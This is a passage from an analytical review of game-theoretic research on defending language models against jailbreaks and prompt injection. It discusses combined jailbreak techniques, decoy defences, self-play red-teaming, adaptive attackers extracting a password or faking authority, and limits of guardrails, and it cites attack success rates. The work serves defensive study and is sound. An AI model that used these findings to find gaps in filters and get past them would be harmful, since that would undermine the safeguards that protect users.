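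Let N be the number of possible combinations. To stop an intent with probability m, the defender has to spend m on every one of its N combinations, because the attacker will use any weaker one. That costs N × m. Each unit of budget spent on an intent with probability p therefore stops a share p/N of all attacks. This share is largest for the likeliest intent, so the defender should spend everything there. If c is no larger than N, the defender stops that intent with probability c/N, and

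attacker's success rate = 1 − (c/N) × (probability of the likeliest intent)

Suppose there are 20 techniques, the budget is 10, and the most likely intent has a probability of 0.5. An attacker who uses one technique has 20 options, so the success rate is 1 − (10/20) × 0.5 = 0.75. With two techniques there are 190 combinations, and the success rate is 0.974. With three there are 1,140 combinations, and the success rate is 0.996. Wu and colleagues conclude that the defence fails completely as attackers combine more and more techniques.

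Much of the attacker's success in this example comes from intents that the defender ignores. Doubling the budget to 20 would be enough to stop every one-technique attack with the most likely intent, but the half of attackers with other intents would still face no defence. The attacker's success rate is highest when all intents are equally likely, reaching 0.95 with ten intents and one technique.

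A developer would also need to weigh intents by how much harm they do. Wu and colleagues include each intent's importance to the attacker in its probability. If that importance doesn't match the harm, a developer who follows the formula could spend the whole budget on a common but mild kind of misuse.

### Defences that cover more than one combination

The formula assumes that defending against one combination does nothing to stop any other. This is a very strong assumption, since a filter trained to catch a harmful request presented as fiction will probably catch some requests presented as fiction in French. The table shows the attacker's success rate in the example under this assumption and two alternatives.

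| Techniques combined | Combinations | No effect on other combinations | 5% effect on every other combination | One detector per technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.750 | 0.513 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 190 | 0.974 | 0.725 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 0.996 | 0.746 | 0.563 |

In the fourth column, each unit spent on one combination gives 0.05 units of protection against every other combination for the same intent. The attacker's success rate then levels off at 0.75 as they combine more techniques.

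In the last column, the defender spends the budget on 20 detectors, one for each technique. Each detector spots its technique half the time, independently of the other detectors and whatever else is in the prompt. Adding techniques then hurts the attacker, because each one is another chance to get caught. Assuming this independence is too optimistic, since one technique can disguise another. But the example shows that the main conclusion comes from the assumption that the defender must deal with every combination separately.

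Wu and colleagues recognise the problem and extend their game so that protection can carry over between combinations. They show that each increase in the budget then helps no more than the last, and advise defenders to favour measures that work against many attacks. They also limit the total help that a combination can receive from effort spent on all combinations. They say this rules out a defence that covers everything at once, but a single repair could still help every combination without any of them exceeding the limit.

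The defender's success depends on how widely a repair's protection spreads as the number of combinations grows. If effort on one combination fully protected just four others, an attacker using three techniques would still succeed 97.8% of the time. If it slightly protected all the others, as in the fourth column, the defender would do far better. Researchers could measure this spread by training a filter on some combinations and testing it on others.

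### Techniques that spoil the answer

The basic game also treats every success as equally valuable. In practice, a request hidden behind several techniques may get a garbled or vague answer, an effect much like the jailbreak tax. The extended game therefore assumes that an answer's value eventually falls towards zero as k increases. Wu and colleagues prove that there is then a best number of techniques, beyond which the attacker does worse. If each technique in the example reduced an answer's value by 20%, the attacker's expected gain would be 0.60 with one, 0.62 with two and 0.51 with three. A defender could then concentrate on short combinations.

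Their experiments suggest that the attacker loses little by adding the second technique. They used ten techniques against models with a filter, and counted a success when a reply got past the defence and another language model rated it at least slightly helpful. On GPT-3.5, the success rate was 45% with one technique and 50% with two. The average helpfulness of successful replies fell only from about 1.6 to 1.5, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 4 (full help). Both averages are low, so many of these successes would have been of limited use.

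On Llama 2, the attack by Wu and colleagues succeeded on 25% of attempts, compared with 19% for a rival method. But when they took helpfulness into account, their attack's average score was 0.29, compared with 0.50 for the rival method.

Wu and colleagues also present the results on GPT-3.5 as support for the theory's claim that more combinations help the attacker. The success rate rose from 20% with a list of two techniques to 31% with five and 45% with ten. This is weak support, because an attacker who can pick the best of ten techniques should do at least as well as one who can pick from two, whatever the defender's budget. The formula also fits the data poorly. If we estimate its other terms from the 45% for ten techniques, it predicts 88% for the 45 possible pairs, far above the measured 50%.

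In simulations, a defender repeatedly adjusted its budget and an attacker responded. The results approached the predicted values, but the simulated players followed the rules of the basic game, including the rule that protection never carries over. The simulations therefore confirm the algebra but do not test whether real defences work this way.

### Misleading the attacker

Because spreading the budget over every combination works so badly in their game, Wu and colleagues propose misleading attackers about where the defence is weak. For each intent, the defender makes one combination look like the weakest and puts its effort there. The defence might, for example, appear to accept a harmful request but return a harmless, uninformative answer. An attacker who falls for this uses the decoy, so the defender needs only one unit of budget to stop an intent completely, instead of N. The attacker's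 success rate becomes

1 − (total probability of the c likeliest intents)

when c is a whole number. Suppose the example has 20 intents, and the 19 less likely ones are equally likely. A budget of 10 then covers intents with a total probability of 0.737, and the attacker's success rate is 0.263 regardless of how many techniques they combine. Wu and colleagues prove that this is never worse for the defender than spreading the budget, and describe the defence as optimal.

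The proof assumes that every attacker believes the decoy is the weakest point and keeps using it even though it never gives them anything useful. An attacker who checks the answers would soon become suspicious, and one who knows the theory would expect the defender to lie. Anyone who tries a different combination will always succeed, because the defender has left the others undefended.

If a share b of attackers believes the deception, the attackers' success rate in the example is 1 − 0.737b. Deception beats spreading the budget if it fools more than 34% of attackers who use one technique, or more than 3.6% of those who use two. The second threshold is low because spreading the budget over 190 combinations achieves almost nothing under the basic assumptions. If protection carried over between combinations, deception would have to fool many more attackers to be the better choice.

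Wu and colleagues forced the attacking program to use the combinations against which each model had defended best, so they did not test whether anyone would believe such a deception. The restriction reduced the program's success rate by between 40% and 71% on the four main models, which shows that some combinations work much better than others. On GPT-4, where the reduction was smallest, about 31% of attacks still succeeded. The theory assumes that the defender can protect the decoys completely, but these results do not show that it can.

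*Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) warns against building a defence around where the attacker is expected to strike, even if the prediction comes from a game. Such a defence lacks the guarantee of an equilibrium defence, which holds whichever of the modelled attacks the attacker chooses. Deception can work without predicting where the attacker will strike. In *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* (2023), the defender of a computer network places decoy machines, and both sides randomise in equilibrium. Attackers can know that there are decoys and how likely each position is, but they still risk hitting one because they don't know where the defender has put them this time.

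## Simulated attackers and defenders that learn from each other

A guarantee from a zero-sum game covers only the attacks included in the game, so researchers have to list them. Instead, they can have a language model play the attacker and generate its own attacks. Another model can play the defender, or one model can play both roles. Some researchers use these simulations to test a finished defence, and others use them to train one.

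### One round

*MAGIC* trains two separate models against each other. One round goes as follows:

1. A program picks a request from a list that is half harmful and half harmless.
2. The attacker rewrites the request to make a harmful one look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious.
3. The defender replies. It sees the rewritten request but not the attacker's reasoning.
4. A judge, which is a third language model, labels the reply as harmful or harmless, and as a refusal or an answer.
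5. The program turns the labels into scores and uses them to update one of the players.

The players take turns to learn. While the attacker stays fixed, the defender writes a group of replies to each prompt, and the program compares each reply's score with the others:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The defender then stays fixed while the attacker learns in the same way from a group of rewrites.

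A test can use similar rounds without changing either model's parameters. The attacker then learns only by reading earlier exchanges before it writes its next attempt.

### Testing with an attacker that reads the answers

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a test of this kind with 21 scenarios. In one, the defender is a coding assistant that has seen a previous user's password, and the attacker wins if the password appears in a reply. In another, the defender decides which papers a conference accepts, and the attacker controls the authors' response to the reviews of a low-scoring paper. A program uses fixed rules to check whether the attack succeeded.

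Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests. Each contest ended when the attacker succeeded or after 15 rounds. The table shows the percentage of contests the attackers had won by each round.

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 defends | GPT-5.4 defends | Gemini 2.5 Pro defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
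| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 |

These figures come from the later version of the paper. In the conference abstract, Jain and colleagues give a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds.

All the rows use the same contests, so differences in scenarios, models or scoring can't explain the rise. But later rounds give the attacker more attempts and more information. To separate these effects, Jain and colleagues ran three scenarios with an attacker that had 15 attempts but couldn't see its earlier attempts or the replies. It won none of 36 contests, while an attacker that could see them won 13. Opus was the attacker in 11 of those 13, so the benefit of feedback may depend on how capable the attacker is.

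The defender, by contrast, remembers nothing from one round to the next. This is realistic for an attacker who opens a new chat after each failure, but not for long conversations or for developers who monitor accounts and ban suspicious users. In another experiment, giving the defender a memory cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%, although the attacker's instructions still described a defender with no memory. With instructions written for a defender that remembers, the rate was 15%, but those instructions may just have been worse, since an attacker using them succeeded only 4% of the time against a defender without a memory.

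Results also varied widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. In a repeat with more contests, attackers got the password from Opus half the time and from Gemini 5% of the time. They got Gemini to accept the low-scoring paper 43% of the time, but never got Opus to accept it.

Tests like this can show which attacks a defence stops. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the main material. In the two scenarios that relied on faked authority, successful attacks fell from 23 out of 90 to none. The paragraph did not reduce password leaks, which occurred in 18 of 45 contests both with and without it.

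### Rewards in training

The rewards determine what the players learn. The table shows the main cases in *MAGIC*, assuming each part of the score is worth one point.

| Original request | Defender's reply | Points for harmlessness | Points for refusing correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
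| Harmless | Helpful answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker gets the negative of the defender's total, plus or minus a reward for using the right format. Without the points for refusing correctly, a defender could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Self-RedTeam, the 2025 system presented in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, uses similar rewards but has one model play both attacker and defender. Self-RedTeam also rewards the attacker for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, so that the defender still sees both kinds.

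In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to both zero-sum rewards and shared parameters. If the judge expects good answers, a zero-sum attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which does little to teach the defender to resist jailbreaks. Their attacker is instead rewarded when the defender helps with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. They also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks can't be a safe defender. *MAGIC* makes the related point that the two roles pull shared parameters in opposite directions. Both systems did better than Self-RedTeam in most of their own tests, but each differs from it in several ways, so the results don't show how much separating the models helped.

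### What an equilibrium would guarantee

The theory behind *MAGIC* assumes a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which the defender must have a best response to every possible prompt. An ordinary equilibrium would allow the defender to plan bad responses to prompts that the attacker never sends.

*MAGIC* proves that if the defender plays a best response, every reply it might give is safe, meaning that it scores at least zero. The proof assumes that every prompt has at least one safe reply, such as a refusal. If the defender chooses among several replies at random, each must get the highest possible score, because dropping a worse one would raise the average. Since a safe reply is always available, that highest score is at least zero.

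The proof doesn't depend on what the attacker does. It shows that a defender that gives a best response to every prompt is safe, which is close to true by definition. The hard part is producing such a defender. The guarantee also depends on the judge's accuracy, since a harmful reply that the judge scores highly counts as safe.

Self-RedTeam's theorem assumes an ordinary equilibrium of a zero-sum game, where the attacker can't lower the defender's score by switching prompts. The defender could always get zero by refusing, so its *average* score on any prompt must be at least zero. As *MAGIC* points out, individual replies can still score below zero. For example, if nine out of ten replies to a prompt score 0.5 and the tenth scores −1, the average is 0.35.

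Both theorems assume, without showing, that training reaches the equilibrium. *MAGIC* describes computing an exact equilibrium as generally intractable for large language models, and only approximates one. The defender trains on the prompts the attacker sends and tries a few replies to each, whereas the theorem requires a best response to every possible prompt.

The results suggest that training did not reach that point. On a list of ready-made jailbreaks, the judge used in training still labelled about 20% of one trained model's replies as harmful.

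### Results against unfamiliar attackers

*MAGIC* also tested that model, a version of the small, open Qwen2.5 7B, against attacks not used in training. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (gradient search) | 43.9 | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
| TAP (branching search over rewrites) | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
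| AutoDAN (evolutionary search) | 47.8 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (collects strategies) | 75.0 | 66.9 | 54.7 |
| X-Teaming (several messages) | 94.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 |

Training helped against every attack, including kinds the defender had not been trained on, but it helped much less against the strongest ones. X-Teaming still succeeded on 85.4% of requests, where success means that at least one of ten strategies worked. On a standard list of ready-made jailbreaks, the attack success rate against the same model fell from 36.5% to 2.3%, so a developer who used only that list would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

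The game may have contributed less than these figures suggest. *MAGIC* also trained a defender on plain requests, without an attacker. The attacks that succeeded 20% of the time against the full system succeeded 12.7% of the time against this defender. However, it answered only about half of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, while the full system answered 97%. On this test, the main benefit of the game was fewer unnecessary refusals.

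Results also depend on who does the testing. Self-RedTeam's developers reported that it cut PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5 7B by 39%. *MAGIC* found a cut of 28%, and Paulus and colleagues found 17%. The three tests used different judges and settings, and perhaps different versions of the model, but both outside groups found a smaller effect.

### How two learners can cycle

Training an attacker and a defender against each other can fail to settle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the two take turns learning and each switches to the move that beats the other's current one, they keep changing moves forever.

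| Step | Who learns | Attacker's move | Defender's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Rock | Scissors |
| 1 | Defender | Rock | Paper |
| 2 | Attacker | Scissors | Paper |
| 3 | Defender | Scissors | Rock |
| 4 | Attacker | Paper | Rock |
| 5 | Defender | Paper | Scissors |
| 6 | Attacker | Rock | Scissors |

Every update turns a loss into a win, so each learner seems to be making progress, but after six updates both are back where they started. They never reach the equilibrium, in which each player picks each move a third of the time. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that self-play assumes a player who beats the latest opponent will also beat earlier ones, an assumption that fails in games like this.

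Language models could cycle between role-play and splitting attacks, as in the two-filter example, if the defender trains only on the latest attack and forgets how to handle the other. This cycle isn't inevitable, and better training can help, because a defender that sees each prompt before replying could learn to refuse every harmful request.

One remedy is to train the learner against a mixture of all earlier opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that this prevents cycles but can waste a lot of practice on weak opponents. A refinement is to choose opponents according to how often the learner beats them.

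Paulus and colleagues generated the training conversations using a running average of each model's recent versions. One set of ready-made jailbreaks succeeded 8.5% of the time with this averaging and 49.5% without it. They suggest that without averaging, the models overfit to recent changes. Keeping the attacker fixed raised the success rate only to 16.6%, so in this system the averaging mattered more than having an attacker that learned.

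Researchers can check for cycles by saving versions of both players during training, then testing every saved attacker against every saved defender. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) did this in *GPT-Red* while developing OpenAI's automated attacker for prompt injections. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender, which is good evidence against a cycle in that experiment.

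*MAGIC* made a similar comparison and concluded that the game gradually stabilised and reached an equilibrium. Stability alone doesn't show that the game reached an equilibrium. If all of an attacker's rewrites fail and get the same score, every advantage is zero, so the attacker has nothing to learn from even if a successful attack exists.

### Defenders that overfit to their training partner

In rock-paper-scissors, a defender that always plays paper wins every game against a training partner that always plays rock, but loses every game to someone who plays scissors. The equilibrium strategy, which picks each move at random with equal probability, wins only a third of its games against the same partner, though nobody can exploit it. The worse defender would therefore score higher in a test against the training partner.

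In the Self-RedTeam experiments, a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks soon became almost perfect against them. But on other ready-made jailbreaks, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way failed 51% of the time, compared with 27% for one trained by self-play.

Attackers also overfit to the defender they train against. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, while one trained through self-play used no tactic in more than 30%. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of strategies. They also found that training against many defenders encouraged attackers to look for weaknesses specific to each one.

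Attacks found against one model may be poor evidence of how well another would hold up. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attacks, 67% of the replays worked on the original target but only 12% worked on other models.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show why the choice of test matters. When the company tested the model with GPT-Red, fewer than 4% of the attacks succeeded in scenarios kept out of training. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had trained the model partly on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI also replayed prompt injections that people had written for a 2025 competition, and none worked. This was a static test, because those people had not had a chance to adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

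### What simulations say about human attackers

A simulated attack that succeeds is useful evidence because a person could send the same text, but one that fails may only mean that the attacking model was weak. Jain and colleagues ran contests in which Opus won 16.8% of the time as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%, against the same three defenders. They also note that human testers can try strategies that language models are trained to refuse, and recommend using both human testers and simulated attackers.

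Simulations can also overstate the danger by giving the attacker more feedback than a real one would get. GPT-Red can test its attacks on the defender before submitting one, and sometimes receives a full record of what the defender did, along with the probability the defender assigned to each word it produced.

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from the 2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red did much better than the people, while GPT-5.5 did about as well as them when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender. Nasr and colleagues had found that an older automated attacker did worse than their human testers as a group. Simulated attackers have improved, but Wallace and colleagues caution that people might still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

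A developer choosing a defence also needs to know whether the same defences hold up best against simulated and human attackers. To find out, researchers could have both groups attack several defended models, with the same goals, access, budget and judge, and compare how the defences rank. Two unrelated rankings would match exactly by chance one time in six with three defences, but only one time in 720 with six.

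The comparison should also include attacks on a model before and after self-play training, made by people whose attacks played no part in that training. For example, simulated and human attackers might both succeed 40% of the time before training, and the simulated attacker only 4% of the time afterwards. If the human rate also falls to about 4%, the training has taught the model to resist people as well. If it falls only to 30%, most of the apparent gain was specific to the simulated attacker. Researchers would need about 350 independent human attempts on each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% at the 5% significance level. They would need more if one person's attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

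## Leader-follower games of investment, repair and deterrence

Training against simulated attackers is one way to find weaknesses and repair them. Developers also learn about weaknesses from human testers, bounty programmes and real incidents. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) examines when repeated discovery and repair will protect a system, and how much a developer should spend on them if attackers respond to the spending.

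### Repairing a fixed list of weaknesses

Majumdar and Chavan start with a fixed list of N open weaknesses, meaning attacks that still work. In every round, testers have at least a probability ε of finding each open weakness, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The developer repairs each weakness they find before the next round, and no later update undoes the repair.

A given weakness then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one survives can't be more than the sum of the N separate chances, so

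P(any weakness remains after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t

The paper's bound requires ln(N/δ)/ε rounds to keep this chance below δ. With 1,000 weaknesses and ε = 0.01, a developer can be 95% confident after 991 rounds that none remain. A million weaknesses would take only 1,682 rounds, but halving ε would roughly double the number of rounds for 1,000 weaknesses, to 1,981.

In practice, N and ε are linked. If testers try one attack per round, picked at random from the list, ε is 1/N, and clearing 1,000 weaknesses takes about 9,900 rounds. Testers can't go through every prompt one by one, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

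The assumption that repairs last is also a strong one. Majumdar and Chavan point out that further training can disrupt a model's earlier safety training. Suppose each repaired weakness in the example has a 0.1% chance per round of reopening, and each open one has exactly a 1% chance of being found and repaired. The number of open weaknesses then settles at about 91 out of 1,000.

To catch such failures, they suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks and harmless prompts. Every new version of a filter would have to block all the attacks and pass all the harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would fail. Their prototype runs this check automatically. It can confirm that a repair still works on the stored prompts, but not that it works on reworded attacks.

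### One repair for a family of attacks

A good repair usually stops more than the prompt that revealed the problem, so Majumdar and Chavan group attacks into families, each of which a single repair can stop. If testers have a chance of at least η of finding some member of a family in each round, that family remains unrepaired after t rounds with probability at most (1 − η)^t. The number of families then replaces the number of attacks in the bound.

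Suppose 1,000 attacks fall into 50 families of 20, and testers try one attack at random per round. Repairing them all takes 7,485 rounds on average if each repair blocks a single attack, but 225 if each repair blocks a whole family. This gain depends on testers being able to find every family. A family that turned up only once in 1,000 rounds on average would probably remain unrepaired long after the others were repaired.

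A repair may also fail to fix the whole family. If testers find a family with probability 2% per round and the repair then works half the time, the chance of closing it is 1% per round. The family still closes eventually, provided failed repairs don't undo earlier ones, but it takes twice as long on average.

How far real repairs spread is the same unknown that decided the outcome in Wu and colleagues' game of combined techniques.

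### When new attacks keep appearing

Longer context windows, new tools and new permissions create attacks that were impossible before. Majumdar and Chavan show that every attack still gets repaired eventually, as long as each one keeps some minimum chance of being discovered after it becomes possible. But there may never be a moment when all of them are repaired.

Suppose ten new weaknesses appear every week and each open one has a 5% chance of being found and repaired that week. The average weakness then lasts 20 weeks. The developer eventually repairs every one, but about 200 are open at any time. An attacker needs only one of them, so for a growing system the number open now is more informative than the share of discovered weaknesses that have been repaired.

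Testing can become less frequent over time without leaving a weakness open forever, as long as the chance of finding it in each round doesn't fall too quickly. The paper's condition is that the sum of these chances over all future rounds must be infinite. If the chance is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, testers are certain to find the weakness eventually, but if it falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that they never will.

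A developer can combine automated tests, human testers and incident reports, since each may find attacks that the others miss. Incident reports, unlike the other two, arrive after an attack has worked. They can prevent a repeat, but a weakness counts as repaired in the mathematics even if its discovery involved serious harm.

### Why a fixed set of guardrails is incomplete

Vassilev (2025), who was first author on NIST's taxonomy of attacks, reaches a much more pessimistic result in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. He argues that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every prompt that violates a policy. His argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no fixed set of rules can prove every true statement of arithmetic.

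The argument is about a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. An example statement is "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. So if there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true for all but finitely many of them.

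If the checker could verify the statement for some x, a short program could search through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepted a proof, then output the prompt it was about. The program needs about log₂ n bits to store the number n, plus some fixed instructions, so for large enough n it is shorter than n bits. Its output would then contradict the statement the checker verified. The checker therefore can't verify any statement of this kind for large n, although many are true.

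This argument validly shows that a checker can't prove everything, but it doesn't establish the conclusion about jailbreaks. The statement the checker can't prove concerns the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. The argument also assumes that the short program can recognise forbidden prompts, since the program goes through them one by one. Finally, a filter that blocks every prompt is a fixed guardrail that no jailbreak can pass.

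Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give a more precise limit. They consider a filter that blocks or passes each of a model's outputs, and assume the model can produce any finite text. A filter that blocks everything a policy forbids and passes everything it permits exists exactly when the policy is *decidable*, meaning some algorithm can always work out whether a text breaks it. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on computer programs that would ever take a harmful action is not, because no algorithm can work out what every program will do. A filter that enforces such a ban without exception must also block infinitely many harmless outputs.

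The limit is weaker than it sounds. If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a perfect filter exists in principle, though nobody may know how to build it. Vassilev extends his theorem to prompts of limited length, but that version has the same gap between program length and harm. His more convincing point is that nobody has the resources to test every prompt that fits in a modern context window.

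A filter that makes infinitely many errors can still err rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks a permitted output. But a low average error doesn't protect against someone who searches for the exceptions. They also find that controlling actions can be easier than judging text. A monitor that sees every action an agent is about to take, and can stop it, can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions.

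Vassilev argues that every fixed defence misses some attack. This is compatible with Majumdar and Chavan's result on repair, which shows that, under their assumptions, for any given attack, some later version of the defence will stop it. For example, suppose attacks form an endless numbered list and version n of a filter stops attacks 1 to n. Every version misses infinitely many attacks, but no attack works forever. If the list is finite, repairs can cover all of it, but attacks outside the list may still succeed.

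Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks and updating their defences. In a NIST news release (2026), he describes the goal as a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

### A race to find a weakness

Majumdar and Chavan's game works out what would make an attacker give up. The developer moves first and decides how much to spend on finding weaknesses and on repairing the system after a break-in. The attacker sees this and chooses how much effort to put into searching. The game covers one weakness, and uses these quantities:

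- m, the rate at which the developer finds the weakness
- μ, the rate at which the developer repairs it after a break-in, so that repair takes 1/μ on average
- a, the attacker's effort
- r, the attacker's rate of discovery per unit of effort
- v, the value to the attacker of each unit of time for which the break-in lasts
- c_A, the cost of each unit of effort, which the attacker pays at the start.

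If the developer finds the weakness first, the opportunity is gone. Both searches have a constant chance of success per unit of time, so the attacker wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m). The expected compromise time is this probability divided by μ. The attacker's expected profit is therefore

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c_A·a

One more unit of effort adds vrm/(μ(ra + m)²) to the expected gain and costs c_A. The gain shrinks as effort increases, so the attacker should keep adding effort until the two are equal. Solving for a gives the best response:

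a* = (1/r) × [√(vrm/(c_A·μ)) − m]

or zero if this is negative. The attacker stays away if even the first bit of effort costs at least as much as it gains. With a = 0, the gain is vr/(mμ), so deterrence requires

mμ ≥ vr/c_A

A developer can therefore deter the attacker by finding weaknesses faster, repairing them faster, or both. Deterrence is harder when break-ins are worth more to the attacker and easier when searching costs more.

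### More attacks against a better defence

Suppose we measure time in months and money in thousands of dollars, with v = 100, r = 1 and c_A = 1. If m and μ are both 4, the developer takes about a week on average to find the weakness or, after a break-in, to repair it. The attacker's best effort is √100 − 4 = 6. The chance of a break-in is 6/(6 + 4), or 0.60, and the expected compromise time is 0.60/4 = 0.15 months. The table shows how the attacker responds to other defences.

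| Discovery rate (m) | Repair rate (μ) | Attacker's effort | Chance of break-in | Expected compromise time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.00 | 0.60 | 0.150 |
| 8 | 4 | 6.14 | 0.43 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.07 | 0.43 | 0.054 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the discovery rate m from 4 to 8 increases the attacker's effort slightly, from 6 to 6.14, but cuts the chance of a break-in from 0.60 to 0.43. The effect is larger when m starts lower. Raising it from 1 to 4 increases effort by half but still makes break-ins less likely.

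The attacker tries harder because the race has become closer. Against a slow developer, a little effort is usually enough to win. As the developer gets faster, extra effort makes more difference to who wins, until the attacker's chance of winning is too low to justify the effort. In this example, effort peaks at m = 6.25, where the attacker wins half the time, and falls to zero at m = 25.

A rise in attacks is therefore not evidence that a defence has got worse. A developer who judged its defences by attempts per day could abandon a working improvement. Attempts per weakness might fall while attempts per day rise, because a faster developer ends each search sooner. A better measure is how many attacks succeed and how long each success lasts.

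Doubling the repair rate instead of discovery cuts the attacker's effort from 6 to 3.07, because a break-in that ends sooner is worth less. It reduces the chance of a break-in to 0.43, the same as doubling discovery does, because that chance depends only on the product mμ. But it also halves the length of each break-in, so the expected compromise time is 0.054 months, compared with 0.109 when discovery is doubled.

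### When deterrence costs too much

Deterring the attacker completely may cost more than it saves. Suppose the developer in the example loses $400,000 per month of compromise, or $100,000 per break-in when μ is 4. Starting from m = 4, each extra unit of discovery costs $2,500. The developer has three main options if it leaves the repair rate alone:

| Discovery rate (m) | Chance of break-in | Extra spending | Expected loss | Total |
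|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 16 | 0.20 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| 25 | 0 | $52,500 | $0 | $52,500 |

The best choice is to raise m to 16 and accept a 20% chance of a break-in. Going on to 25 would cost another $22,500 to prevent an expected loss of $20,000. If κ is the price of a unit of discovery and L is the developer's loss per unit of compromise time, full deterrence is worth buying only when

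κ ≤ L·c_A/(2vr)

In the example, the limit for full deterrence is $2,000, and above $5,000 extra discovery isn't worth buying at all. The limit for full deterrence rises with the developer's loss and falls with the attacker's gain, so deterrence makes most sense against attacks that do much more harm than they are worth to the attacker.

The developer does much better if it can also buy faster repair at $2,500 per unit. The cheapest way to deter the attacker is to raise both rates to 10, which costs $30,000, but the best choice is just short of deterrence, with m at about 6.5 and μ at about 9.8, for a total of about $29,000. The chance of a break-in is still 20%, the same as when the developer could buy only discovery, but a break-in now lasts about three days on average instead of a week. Reporting only the chance of a break-in would miss this improvement.

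Majumdar and Chavan find that when attacks are very cheap, putting all the extra money into repair can be best. In one of their examples, spending it only on repair instead of only on discovery cut the expected compromise time from 0.79 to 0.30 units and the developer's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. As attacks became more expensive, spending on discovery first rose because it had become more effective, then fell because the attacker needed less deterring.

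### The economics of security investment

These trade-offs come from an older literature on how much companies should spend on computer security. Its best-known model is in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). A company faces a fixed threat and can pay to make a breach less likely. Each extra dollar helps less than the last, so the company should stop when another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar.

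Gordon and Loeb prove that, for two broad families of curves relating security spending to risk, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss expected without the spending. Suppose a company's expected loss is $400,000, the first $100,000 of spending would halve it, and a total of $300,000 would cut it to a quarter. With a curve of that shape, the company should spend $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss.

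They also show that the most vulnerable information isn't always the best to protect. In one example with $400,000 at stake, spending on protection is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach before any spending is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range there is little to gain, and above it protection is too expensive.

The threat in this model doesn't react to the defence. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) adds an attacker who sees how strong the defence is and then decides how many attempts to make. In one example, a break-in is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the defender 10, and each attempt costs the attacker 1. Each attempt initially has a 75% chance of success, which the defender can reduce to 75%/(1 + z) by spending z.

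A defender who planned for a single attempt, as in the older model, would spend 1.74 and cut the chance per attempt to 27%. But the attacker would respond with about 3.6 attempts and get in 69% of the time, so the defender's total cost would be 8.6. If the defender spent 6.88, each attempt would have less than a 10% chance of winning 10, so even one attempt would not be worth its cost. Ebel and Mitra call this amount the "Price of Deterrence". It is the defender's best choice in this example, although it is far above 37% of the expected loss.

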